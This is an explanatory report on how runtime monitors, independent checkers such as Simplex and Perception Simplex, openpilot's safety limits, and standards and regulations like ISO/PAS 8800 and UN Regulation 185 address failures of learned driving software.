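A monitor's score depends heavily on what the test set contains. In the landing experiment, the image-properties monitor caught every error under medium noise, but about a fifth of the errors in ordinary images and less than a sixth under medium frosted blur. Some tests measure only how well a monitor separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A monitor can do that perfectly and still miss every mistake the network makes on familiar images.

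A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, must connect such scores to a vehicle's behaviour. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) includes a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians on rural roads and includes an out-of-distribution check. The safety case contains all 34 items that the AMLAS method prescribes for machine learning, so outsiders can inspect each step. But SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the paper warns that it "shall never be used in a real vehicle". Even if the argument is sound, it may not apply to real roads, where the images differ from the simulator's.

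Even on the right images, a test score supplies only part of what the argument needs. A monitor reduces the number of crashes only if

*R* × *c* > *F* × *q*,

where *R* is the hourly rate of perception errors that would cause a crash, *c* is the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents, *F* is the hourly rate of false alarms, and *q* is the chance that a false alarm causes a crash. This treats all crashes as equally serious.

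Suppose perception makes such an error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor catches 90 percent of these errors, 80 percent of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then prevents the crash in 95 percent of cases. Then *c* = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68, so the monitor prevents 0.68 crashes per 10,000 hours. With one false alarm every 28 hours, the car also brakes needlessly about 360 times in that period. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 0.36 crashes, about half as many as it prevents.

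With 29 false alarms an hour, the same monitor would cause 290 crashes. Engineers would have to make it less sensitive, which would lower *c*, or replace the emergency stop with a milder response, which would lower *q*.

A typical test set of separate images gives only the 90 percent figure and a false-alarm rate per image. It can't show whether alarms come in time or in long runs, because both depend on sequences of images. It also can't show whether the driver responds or the car behind stops. A bad score can still rule a monitor out without a road test, for example if the monitor misses most errors under a common kind of blur.

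Developers can measure *F* before release by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it records alarms but cannot brake, and having people review the recordings. False alarms are common enough to count with a modest fleet. Measuring *c* is much harder because it requires many dangerous perception errors on real roads, and these are rare in any car safe enough to drive there.

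## Independent checks on learned driving commands, 2017 to 2026

Driving commands are easier to check than a perception network's output. Engineers have no simple definition of a pedestrian to check that output against, but they can use basic physics to show that a command to keep accelerating towards a wall is dangerous, however the software produced that command. They can therefore let a neural network drive and place a separate check between it and the steering, brakes and motor.

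### When to take over from the network

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known version of this idea in 2001 and called it Simplex. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues describe it in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system. A simple, verifiable monitor tracks the system's state and switches to a simple, verified safe controller before that state becomes dangerous. The E-Gas monitor is similar, but it only has to cut power to the throttle, whereas a Simplex backup has to keep controlling the vehicle.

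The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle out of danger. Engineers first work out the set of states from which it can always do so. The monitor then lets the unproven controller act for one more control period only if even the worst possible command would leave the vehicle in that set at the end of the period.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller can brake at 6 m/s². The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the worst command the network can give in that time is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would then cover 2 metres, reach 20.2 m/s and need another 34 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the safe controller while the obstacle is still at least 36 metres away. If it switched at 30 metres, the car would brake at 6 m/s² but still hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

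This rule doesn't depend on how good the network is. A network that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starts braking about 67 metres before the obstacle and normally doesn't trigger the monitor.

### A safe following distance

When the obstacle is a moving car, the monitor also needs an assumption about how hard that car might brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas. Its minimum distance behind another car is

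*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*<sub>r</sub>, the speed of the rear car, which is the one keeping its distance;
- *v*<sub>f</sub>, the speed of the front car;
- *ρ*, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
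- *b*<sub>min</sub>, the least braking the rear car applies afterwards;
- *b*<sub>max</sub>, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term because the front car also keeps moving while it brakes.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking figures are 4 and 8 m/s², the distance is

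10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

At that speed, this is a gap of about two seconds. Other assumptions give very different answers at the same speed.

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate during the response | 35.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
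| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| A slippery road halves both braking figures | 70.5 m |

The braking figures matter most, and choosing them involves a trade-off. Assuming that the rear car brakes gently and the front car brakes hard produces a gap so wide that other drivers will keep cutting into it. Under RSS, the rear car must then restore the distance, and the driver who cut in is responsible if the cars collide before it does so. If the developer instead assumes hard braking by the rear car and gentle braking by the front car, the rear car fits into dense traffic but hits the front car if that car stops harder than expected.

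IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that such a model must include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. Developers choose the values, so two cars can both follow the standard and keep very different distances from the car ahead.

The formula also assumes that the measured speeds and gap are correct. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, the required distance drops to 35.1 metres, about 5 metres too short. If perception misses the front car altogether, the check has no gap to evaluate and approves full speed.

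### Giving the full safety grade to the checker

ASIL decomposition makes this kind of check attractive to developers of learned software because it lets them split an ASIL D requirement into D and QM. Suppose "do not hit the vehicle ahead" is an ASIL D requirement. The argument is that a checker developed to ASIL D can meet it alone, with code short enough for an assessor to read, so the network, with its millions of weights, can stay at QM. The company could then retrain the network every month without repeating the safety assessment of the checker.

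This is a good argument, but it covers only the hazards the checker can prevent. A following-distance rule doesn't stop a network from running a red light. The checker can also create a hazard by braking hard on a motorway for no reason, so engineers have to grade that failure too.

The quality of a QM-graded network still matters. If the network gives a dangerous command once in ten hours and the checker misses one such command in a million, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours, ten times as often as the usual ASIL D limit for hardware failures allows. A better network would make the car depend on the checker less often.

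A larger problem arises if the checker takes its distances from the network it is supposed to check. The two parts then aren't independent, because both fail if the network misses a car. The network itself would need to meet ASIL D, which the argument was meant to avoid. If the checker uses its own neural network, that second network would need to meet ASIL D instead. The argument therefore needs a form of perception that engineers can verify.

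### Detecting obstacles without classifying them

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues built such a checker by limiting what it has to detect. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In each, the driving software had missed or ignored something in the vehicle's path, such as a truck or a crash barrier.

To avoid hitting an obstacle, a car needs to know how far away it is and which stretch of road it blocks. The car doesn't need to classify the obstacle, and it needs the exact height only if the obstacle is high enough to drive under, like an overhead sign. Engineers need a firm limit on how much the measured distance can exceed the true distance, because an overestimate may cause a crash, whereas an underestimate may cause needless braking.

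The checker uses an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering, which relies on geometry instead of training. A lidar on the roof sends out laser beams at different vertical angles. On a flat road, each beam lands a little further away than the one below it, and a line between neighbouring landing points is level. When a beam hits an obstacle, that line rises sharply. The software marks a point as an obstacle if the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees. One core of an embedded computer can process a full scan in 40 milliseconds.

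Engineers can calculate in advance what this method will detect. In simplified form, it always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles have to be taller because the beams spread apart.

Suppose 64 beams cover an angle of 20 degrees evenly. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are about 28 centimetres apart, so at least two beams hit any upright obstacle 55 centimetres high, enough to detect it. For a person lying in the road, perhaps 25 centimetres high, two hits are guaranteed only within about 23 metres.

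A car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within those 23 metres from speeds up to about 55 km/h. Above that speed, the network may still detect the person early enough for the car to stop, but the checker can't guarantee it. A regulator could choose the smallest obstacle that matters and use the same calculation to derive the highest permitted speed. Testing a neural network gives only a detection rate, which depends on the test images.

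The guarantee holds only under several conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a strong enough signal. Fog, dust, smoke and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. With the lidar in the study, this means 17 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of that lidar reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need extra sensors mounted lower on the car.
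- Data must reach the checker on time and intact.

Fog is the most restrictive of these. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze, where the car in the example could guarantee a stop only at speeds up to about 30 km/h. In dense fog the range would be 75 centimetres, so the beams would fade long before reaching the ground and the method would stop working.

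The checker therefore resolves the objection about perception in clear air, but the car still needs a reliable way to detect fog. The design leaves this to other methods. If those methods used a neural network, the safety argument would again depend on a learned component.

### Letting the checker use lane markings

Perception Simplex treats every obstacle in its field of view as if it were in the car's lane, and its only response is a full stop. Therefore, a vehicle parked beside the road can trigger emergency braking. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two connections between the checker and the driving software to reduce such stops.

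One connection sends the network's lane markings to the checker. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further to the side. The other connection sends the obstacle's location to the driving software, which can plan a way around it. The checker then tests the new plan and brakes if it is unsafe.

Using the lane markings breaks with normal practice, because safety standards don't allow a safety layer to rely on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues allow it when the machine-learned output and the function that the checker protects don't depend on each other. For example, obstacle detection and lane detection don't use each other's output. The checker may not use the output of an earlier step that feeds obstacle detection, because a single fault there could cause errors in both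 the network and the checker.

If only obstacle detection fails, both designs still prevent the collision. If lane detection fails at the same time, the newer design gives less protection. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the lane fault alone makes the car drive dangerously, *f*<sub>2</sub> the chance that the missed obstacle does so when nothing intervenes, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the chance that the lane fault misleads the checker.

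| Design | Chance of dangerous driving when both functions fail | With *f*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *f*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>3</sub> = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*<sub>1</sub> | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) | 40% |

Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design's guarantees cover this double failure. They also argue that a self-driving car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

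But their definition of independence lets both functions depend on the same earlier step. In their tests, one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in that data or in shared parts of the network could corrupt both outputs at once and reach the checker through the lane markings. The double failure may therefore be much more common than if the two functions failed independently.

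The tests took place in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The team ran each design ten times in each situation.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Crashed in every run | Finished all 10 runs |
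| Perception Simplex | Stopped in time in every run | Finished 1 run |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane markings | Stopped in time in every run | Finished 7 runs |

None of the cars hit the obstacle in the next lane. The network alone completed that route in about 10.5 seconds, while the successful runs with a checker took about 15.

TransFuser++ couldn't accept an obstacle's location from the checker, so the team tested that connection in another simulator with different planning software. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The other 10 runs showed that replanning helps only if the software changes lane before the checker has to brake. The team hasn't yet tested both connections in one system.

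The lane markings make the checker less intrusive, but a few dozen runs with parked obstacles can't show how either design would perform in traffic. The guarantees cover stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car. That includes much motorway driving, but not a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe.

### openpilot's limits on steering and braking

openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from the US company Comma.ai, applies a simpler check to a neural network in ordinary cars. An owner mounts Comma's device in the car and connects it to the car's internal network. The neural network predicts where to drive from camera images, and openpilot turns the prediction into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Separate safety code, written by hand and running on a microcontroller, checks the commands before they reach the car.

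The code lets openpilot steer only after the driver has switched the system on, and cuts off openpilot's control when the driver brakes or cancels. It also sets fixed limits on how hard openpilot can steer and how quickly the steering command can change. Where openpilot controls the speed, the code also limits acceleration and braking.

The driver is the fallback in this design. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), Comma requires drivers to be ready to take back control at any moment by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. A camera checks whether the driver is distracted or drowsy.

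Some conditions depend on the car or the device. Comma's list of compatible models, *Supported Cars*, has 332 entries. In a 2016–18 Acura ILX, for example, openpilot doesn't accelerate below 26 mph or steer below 25 mph. A fixed device temperature limit of 75 °C has kept openpilot from starting in cars parked in the sun, even though the device would have cooled once the car was moving.

The steering limits give the driver time to react. Suppose they let the car's sideways acceleration grow at no more than 5 m/s³, up to a maximum of 3 m/s². If the network suddenly commands a hard turn, a car with 90 centimetres to spare on each side drifts 10 centimetres in the first half-second and crosses the lane marking after a little over one second. An attentive driver with a hand on the wheel can probably correct this in time, but a driver looking at a phone can't.

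These limits don't help when the network fails to detect a stopped truck. openpilot then keeps sending commands to maintain speed, and those commands are within every limit. The safety code can block commands that exceed the limits, but it can't brake if openpilot hasn't sent a braking command.

A limit on braking also increases the car's stopping distance when openpilot does detect the truck. From 108 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². The limit still makes sense, because a mistaken command to brake at 8 m/s² could cause a rear-end collision. But it means openpilot can't replace an emergency braking system or a driver who is ready to brake.

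### The Comma investigation

In October 2016, NHTSA demanded information about the Comma One, a planned aftermarket driving device, and warned that it could prohibit sales. Fortune (2016) reported that Comma dropped the product the next day. The company then released its driving software as open source, so other developers could modify it.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot and the last three generations of Comma devices, an estimated 30,000 units, as Lambert reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). In five crashes, cars fitted with the devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured another 11. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and suspects that openpilot did not adequately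 detect or respond to the vehicles ahead.

One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the RAV4's back seat. According to Infobae, the RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. NHTSA says modified software may have contributed to some of the crashes, including at least one fatal one.

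A modified version of openpilot can change the driving software, the safety code or both, so the investigators have to establish which hardware and software each car was using. For this type of crash, a change to driver monitoring would probably matter more than a change to the steering limits, because the driver has to brake when openpilot doesn't.

Comma's website warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect the performance of its cruise control. But its advertising, as quoted by NHTSA, promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention. Drivers who believe the advertising may not stay alert, although the fine print requires them to do so at all times.

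The investigation is preliminary, and NHTSA has not determined that the devices are defective. Calculating a crash rate from the five crashes would also require reliable figures on how far people drove with openpilot engaged. But if NHTSA's suspicion is right, tighter limits on openpilot's commands would not have prevented these crashes.

### A conventional stack beside an end-to-end model

If the main driving software fails to command braking, the car needs a second system that can detect the obstacle and brake. Factory-fitted emergency braking can do this if it is left on, but Uber had switched it off in Tempe. Some companies go further and run a second complete set of driving software, or stack, alongside the main one.

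NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with computers and driving software, describes two generations of such software in its safety report. The older generation has separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, while the newer one is a single end-to-end model.

In January 2026, NVIDIA presented driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs an end-to-end learned model and a conventional stack in parallel. The learned model does most of the driving, and the conventional stack serves as a safeguard. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has described an evaluator that lets the learned model drive when confidence in it is high and otherwise switches to the conventional stack.

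This resembles Simplex, but a switch based on confidence is weaker than one based on physics. A Simplex monitor takes over when the car is about to lose the ability to stop, even if the model's confidence is high. A confidence check can leave an overconfident model in control as the car approaches a truck the model has not detected. The conventional stack could still correct the error if it can also brake whenever it detects an obstacle in the car's path.

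The conventional stack is easier to inspect, because an engineer can check whether it detected the truck and where it predicted the truck would go. But it isn't verified in the way the lidar checker is, and according to NVIDIA's report, this kind of software also uses several neural networks for perception. The safeguard therefore comes mainly from the differences between the two stacks, and it is less useful the more often they make the same mistake.

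Suppose each stack misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and brakes needlessly once in 10,000 kilometres, and the car brakes whenever either stack commands it. If their errors are independent, the car misses one stopped vehicle in a million but brakes needlessly once in 5,000 kilometres. A shared weakness, such as a dazzled camera that both stacks use, would make the reduction in missed vehicles much smaller, as with a throttle and its monitor.

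NVIDIA is also exploring learned models that predict how a scene will develop, to determine which perception failures require a fail-safe response and which the car can safely ignore. These models could reduce needless stops. But if a developer lets such a model cancel the checker's braking, a wrong prediction could cause a crash, so the developer can no longer argue that all the learned software is QM.

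## Standards and regulations for AI and automated driving, 2020 to 2026

A developer who can no longer argue that all the learned software is QM needs another way to show that the vehicle is safe. Traditional vehicle rules use a fixed test with a pass mark. In the rollaway test of Standard No. 114, for instance, a vehicle parked on a 10 percent slope may move no more than 150 mm. The result is informative because a parking lock that holds on one such slope will almost certainly hold on another.

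A learned driving system can behave differently at two crossings that look alike to a person. If an authority stages 20 crossings with a dummy pedestrian, a car that hits one pedestrian in eight has a 7 percent chance of passing all 20. More runs would lower that chance, but they would cover only the staged scenario, and a developer who knows the scenario can train for it. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) concludes that the world's roads vary too much to identify and test every situation, so "go-anywhere" approvals will not be practicable in the foreseeable future.

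UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US safety organisation UL published in April 2020, requires the developer to produce a safety case but sets no pass mark and does not prescribe technology or tests. It lists many hazards and topics that the developer must either address or show to be irrelevant, and it calls for an independent assessment. Its main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of robotaxi fleets that stop and ask for help.

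### One claim in a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for the arguments. The developer of an automated minibus might include the following:

- **Claim:** When a person is within 2 metres of the front of the bus, the chance that the bus pulls away is below one in a million.
- **Argument:** A camera network and a set of ultrasonic sensors in the bumper check this space independently. The gate lets the bus move only if both report it clear. If either result is "unknown", the bus stays where it is.
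- **Evidence:** In 3,700 staged departures with a person in front, neither detector missed anyone.

If each detector catches 3,700 departures without a miss, the formula that developers use for road tests under ISO 21448 gives 97.5 percent confidence that each one's miss rate is below one in 1,000. If the two detectors fail independently, multiplying these rates puts the rate at which both miss the same departure below one in a million, with at least 95 percent confidence.

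A good reviewer would question the word "independently", because a thick, dark coat can absorb ultrasound and also make its wearer harder for the camera network to detect. If the ultrasonic sensors miss even 1 percent of the people the network misses, the combined rate is one in 100,000, ten times the target. The reviewer should also ask who stood in front of the bus, because 3,700 departures with adults provide little evidence about how well the system detects toddlers.

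The developer then has to narrow the claim or find new evidence, such as tests of both detectors on people in winter clothing. With only a pass-or-fail test using a standard dummy, the developer would probably never have considered the question.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product, while ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, concentrates on the AI elements. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds.

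ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 doesn't. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply because the unit's safety doesn't depend on perceiving its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned runtime monitor needs its own safety argument.

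ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for the specification to give detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low. The specification therefore offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. An annex gives an example for supervised learning. According to an ISO draft, developers in this example can attach extra justification to a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. In the minibus case, they would attach it to the assumption of independence.

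The specification does not cover hazard analysis, so developers take their safety requirements from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a similar standard. For the minibus, the analysis might allow one collision of this kind in a billion departures. If someone is in front of the bus at one departure in 1,000, and every miss causes a collision, the detectors together may miss one person in a million. If the two detectors are independent and share that requirement equally, the network may miss one person in 1,000.

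ISO/PAS 8800 then has developers refine such a requirement until they can test a learned component against it. Applied to the minibus, the steps could look like this:

1. Define the input space more precisely. The network must handle people from toddlers upwards, whether standing, crouching or lying down, in daylight and under street lights. In other conditions, such as snow on the lens, the output must be "unknown".
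2. Restrict the output errors that matter. A missed person is dangerous, a false detection delays the bus, and a position error matters only if it places the person outside the 2 metres.
3. Choose a metric and a threshold for each error.

An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness in detecting one group. If 5 percent of the people in the test are crouching children, and the network misses one in 50 of them but nobody else, its overall miss rate is exactly one in 1,000, which meets the limit. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately.

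This changes the data the developer needs. A test of 3,700 departures in those proportions includes only 185 crouching children, but the developer needs 3,700 of them to support the same claim for that group. The data clause in ISO/PAS 8800 covers a dataset's whole life, from a safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance.

ISO's draft lists possible measures for the architecture and the training process, including redundancy, robust training, better-calibrated confidence scores, and ways to handle data unlike the training set. The landing-aircraft experiment showed how much monitors can differ in the errors they catch, so a developer whose safety case relies on one of these measures still has to test how well it works in the vehicle concerned.

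After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer collects field data, evaluates the risks it reveals and takes countermeasures. The clause on operation also covers retraining, renewed validation and approval, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument.

ISO states in the scope that the specification covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which cars use to detect pedestrians. An engineer who follows the specification should arrive at a sensible limit on how often a network fails to detect a child, but will have to look elsewhere for a network design that can meet that limit.

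ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I, so ISO 26262 alone would be enough for a car part in that class. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts some of the report's ideas but doesn't use its classes explicitly. ISO/TS 5083, which was still a draft in December 2024, covers automated driving systems as a whole, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

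### One incident in 10,000 hours

In September 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported that China's standardisation authority had approved a project for an international standard on AI safety in vehicles, led jointly by China and the US with experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), current international standards in this area offer only general principles. The new one is meant to add measurable indicators and practical safeguards for automated driving.

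Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, listed the failure rate as a key indicator, with a maximum of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would then divide this allowance among AI subsystems and scenarios. If perception, prediction and planning shared it equally, each could cause at most one incident per 30,000 hours.

This ceiling and the usual ASIL D hardware target of one violation in 100 million hours measure different things, so the ceiling is not necessarily more lenient, even though its rate is 10,000 times as high. The ASIL D target covers only random hardware failures that violate one safety goal. CRI's report does not define an incident, so it is unclear what the ceiling covers.

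The ceiling of one event per 10,000 hours can hardly refer to fatal crashes. The American rate is about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or one per 4 million hours at an average of 25 mph, so the ceiling would allow 400 times as many. It also cannot refer to every wrong output from a perception network. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 360 million in 10,000 hours, and no network described so far comes close to making only one error in that many images.

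An incident is therefore probably something in between, such as an AI failure that forces the vehicle into a fallback or requires a person to intervene. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 15 hours a day, could then have three such incidents every two days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the vehicles respond.

The ceiling has the advantage that developers can test it. They need about 30,000 hours of driving without an incident to show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day can complete in a month. Road tests would take far too long to verify an ASIL D target.

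### UN Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two texts, on 24 June 2026. The two texts share a technical basis, and both cover Level 3 systems and above.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law.

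*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that both texts require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This driver is a general standard of comparison, not a measured average. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. Manufacturers would therefore partly choose the standard for their own products, and the reviewer would have to decide whether they had set it high enough.

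A manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. An auditor examines these procedures. At Uber, for example, an auditor could have asked how test operators' reports of jaywalkers reached the software designers.

Manufacturers then have to show in the safety case that the system itself is safe, using evidence from simulations, track tests and public roads. The final amendments to the Global Technical Regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also require them to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations. A manufacturer using a simulator with ideal sensors, like the one in Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, would have to document that limitation.

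### Failures and the mitigated risk condition

The regulations divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which need a fallback user (a person who takes over on request), and ADSF-2, which don't. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's new term for a minimal risk condition.

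Manufacturers must describe how each feature responds to failures, whether by using a fallback, redundant parts or different kinds of system that do the same job, or by withdrawing some automated functions. HORIBA MIRA suggests organising this with a "Minimum Equipment List" of the subsystems that must be free of faults in each driving mode. For example, a car with a broken rear radar might no longer be allowed to change lanes but could keep driving in its own lane.

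UN Regulation 157 gives figures for the driver's response time and the car's braking, but the new rules leave more of these decisions to the manufacturer. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a vehicle must seek a mitigated risk condition, but not how to reach it or where to stop. Under the draft, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

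SAE argued that features without a fallback user should not be held to a lower standard than features with one. Its proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), says both types must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain.

But the guidance still has the gap that SAE found in the reporting of unsafe stopping places. In July 2026 the group drafting the reporting guidance removed the text about the stop location. Under the new wording, failures to reach a mitigated risk condition include not reaching a safe state in the way the manufacturer documented in the safety case. The group postponed deciding what to do when a stopped vehicle's location contributes to a collision.

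If a manufacturer's safety case allows a vehicle to stop in a traffic lane after losing its connection, the only safeguard is a reviewer who rejects that part of the case beforehand.

The UN working group knows about some of these gaps. In papers from September and October 2026, Britain listed open questions about the definition of a mitigated risk condition and the vehicle's obligations after reaching one. Britain also suggested possible requirements for vehicles when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Canada proposed requiring a system to select a suitable mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one. The group has until January 2029 to draft such changes.

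### Recording and reporting

Vehicles must also carry a data recorder for automated driving. The Global Technical Regulation requires the recording to include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, this window would have covered the approach from the radar's first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. If a robotaxi stopped after a crash and drove off ten seconds later, the second movement would fall outside the window unless it counted as a new event.

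After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events. Serious crashes are rare, so regulators are also looking for warning signs in ordinary driving. In a paper for the UN group, the European Commission tested such indicators on a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this distance alone identifies the crash about 88 percent of the time.

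That is useful for spotting that a new software version follows other cars too closely. It's much less useful for finding individual dangerous moments, because normal driving is so common that most of the moments it flags are harmless. It also can't reveal a pedestrian the system never detected, unless somebody compares the system's output with the images.

### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 will be considered adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in its formal notice of 30 July 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

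The official guidance will probably come later. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive the first applications before they have an agreed explanation of what counts as sufficient evidence.

Approval under Regulation 185 doesn't by itself allow a driverless vehicle onto public roads. The regulation provides a common framework within which each country can issue its own approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

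### The EU's valet parking rules

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they cover only small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards lifting that limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user.

The amendment contains several gates like those in the minibus. In normal operation, the parking feature may switch on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. Its speed may not exceed 30 km/h. If the feature isn't designed to carry occupants, it may operate only when no person or animal is inside the car.

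It also sets out test scenarios in detail. Before a trip, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" close to the car, which must not start. The Cruise robotaxi needed this check before it pulled over with a woman underneath. The tester then places the object at up to eight points along the route, including behind a curve and just after the top of a ramp. The car must stop in front of the object and continue once the tester has removed it.

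One requirement, stricter than anything in a typical safety case, is that the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in front of it, including those that cut in or cross its path. If a child steps out from between parked cars one metre ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 9 km/h or less. The car therefore has to slow to that speed wherever its view is blocked, even though the general limit is 30 km/h.

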